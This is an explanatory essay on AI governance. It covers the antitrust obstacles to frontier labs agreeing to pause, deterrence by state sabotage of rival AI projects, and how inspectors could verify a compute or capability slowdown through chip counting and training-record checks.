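Laboratories that agreed to pause together could break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is the classic example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court might put a joint pause in that category.

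He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop working on it, others would stop work on similar models, and all of them would resume once they had met agreed safety standards. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement.
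- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back its rivals.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, the risk is highest.

Duties to notify, inspect and punish would make a pause credible, but they would also be the best proof that the companies had made an agreement.

The companies could argue that the pause was necessary for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI could be different, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from these companies. But the companies would still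 risk years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general that a friendly federal government could not stop.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk to Anthropic and Google about safety.

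Under antitrust law, talking about safety is much easier to defend than agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the competition authorities said that companies could share technical warnings about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this as a model for AI, but warns that the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or release dates. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls only partial. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

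Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, though he considers one unlikely soon. If the law required every developer to stop at a certain level of capability, developers who obeyed it would not be conspiring. Without one, a company can still announce that it is slowing down and hope that others copy it, because American law does not forbid rivals from following each other's public moves. Others may follow Anthropic's November announcement, but nobody has promised to.

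### Attacking a rival's project

States may also try to stop one another by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building something that could dominate it. They add that a state would have reason to attack even a project whose owners mean no harm, because the owners might lose control of what they build. In the resulting standoff, each side holds back because it expects the other to sabotage any bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

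Sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If that failed, a state might damage power stations or cooling systems, and eventually bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Chan and colleagues also want states to clarify how deterrence would apply, to avoid unintended escalation.

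A simple calculation shows when an attack might seem worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the rival's project would give it a decisive lead, q the chance that an attack would prevent this, L the loss from being dominated, and C the expected cost of retaliation. An attack pays if

p × q × L > C

Suppose L is 100, C is 20 and q is 0.6. The state should attack once p is above one third. If the rival spreads its computers over many sites and q falls to 0.3, p has to exceed two thirds. If the rival has nuclear weapons and C rises to 60, the state gains nothing by attacking, even if it is certain about the danger and q is back at 0.6.

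The attacker would therefore have to know how close the rival was to a decisive lead, where its chips were, and whether it had backup copies of its models elsewhere. Spies would find this hard to learn. Even after METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's permission, its 95 per cent confidence interval for the speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. A foreign intelligence service might put p at 0.2 or 0.6 on the same evidence, and in the first version of the example that difference would determine whether it attacked or waited.

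Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than deterrence by sabotage. A missile launch is unmistakable, and a state threatens to retaliate only after one. Sabotage requires a state to attack first, against a project that grows a little more dangerous every month and may never become decisive. The attack may also not stop the work for long. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger nuclear weapons programme in secret. An AI project could also recover, because chips are replaceable and a copy of a model fits on ordinary storage. Destroying every data centre on Epoch AI's list would leave more than half of the world's AI compute intact.

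Supporters of the idea can reply that a threat can deter even if it is uncertain. A government that fears sabotage might slow its own laboratories down or let the other side inspect them. But it might instead hide its projects or move them underground. Deterrence works best against a long expansion that requires new data centres, which satellites can see. If a laboratory makes most of its progress within months by running better software on chips it already has, the rival might notice too late to stop it.

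### What a verifiable slowdown would need

States would have less reason to attack if they could check that a rival had slowed down. When Anthropic called in June for a verifiable pause, it said it expected to join one if other leading developers did. Felstead explains that Anthropic wanted the agreement to specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge disputes. These terms would all depend on what inspectors could see.

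Rivals would probably start by counting chips. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory and checked what came out. Inspectors could do the same at TSMC and at the Chinese factories that supply Huawei.

Chips already in use are harder to count. If inspectors found 99 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, about 171,000 would still be missing. Running at 30 per cent of their maximum speed, they could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in less than four months. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China vary by far more than that.

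Inspectors would also have to find out what the known chips were doing, since the same chips can serve customers, train a model or run artificial researchers. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights they are working on. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, ask the owner for the training record that led to the saved weights, and repeat small parts of the training to check the record. This could expose a forbidden training run without inspectors having to watch it.

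The number of visits matters because a run may be over in a few months. Suppose a country has 100 declared sites, and inspectors visit ten of them at random each month and always recognise a violation. They would have only a 27 per cent chance of discovering a forbidden three-month run at one site. To raise the chance above 50 per cent, the level that kept team B from cheating in the race model with an enmity of 0.5, they would have to visit 21 sites a month. With an enmity of 0.8, they would have to visit 42. These visits would miss any undeclared site, so the inspectors would also need satellite images, electricity records and protection for whistleblowers.

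A fixed limit on training compute would also lose its effect as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient every year, governments would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to hold capability steady.

Amodei therefore prefers limits on capability to limits on compute. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory might stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. In addition, nobody can measure a model's capability before it is trained.

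Research that needs little compute is the hardest to limit. During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, its newest model may still work on safety, and Tech Trenches notes that the company itself decides which work counts as safety. The same experiment can often advance both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that lets people correct a model more reliably may also make it a better researcher.

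For now, inspectors could learn a good deal by interviewing researchers, since only thousands work on frontier AI, as Chan and colleagues point out. As AI agents take over their work, there will be fewer people to ask, and inspectors would need the agents' records. These could show whether a laboratory was still improving its models on a few thousand chips, but they would also contain the methods that every laboratory most wants to keep from its rivals.
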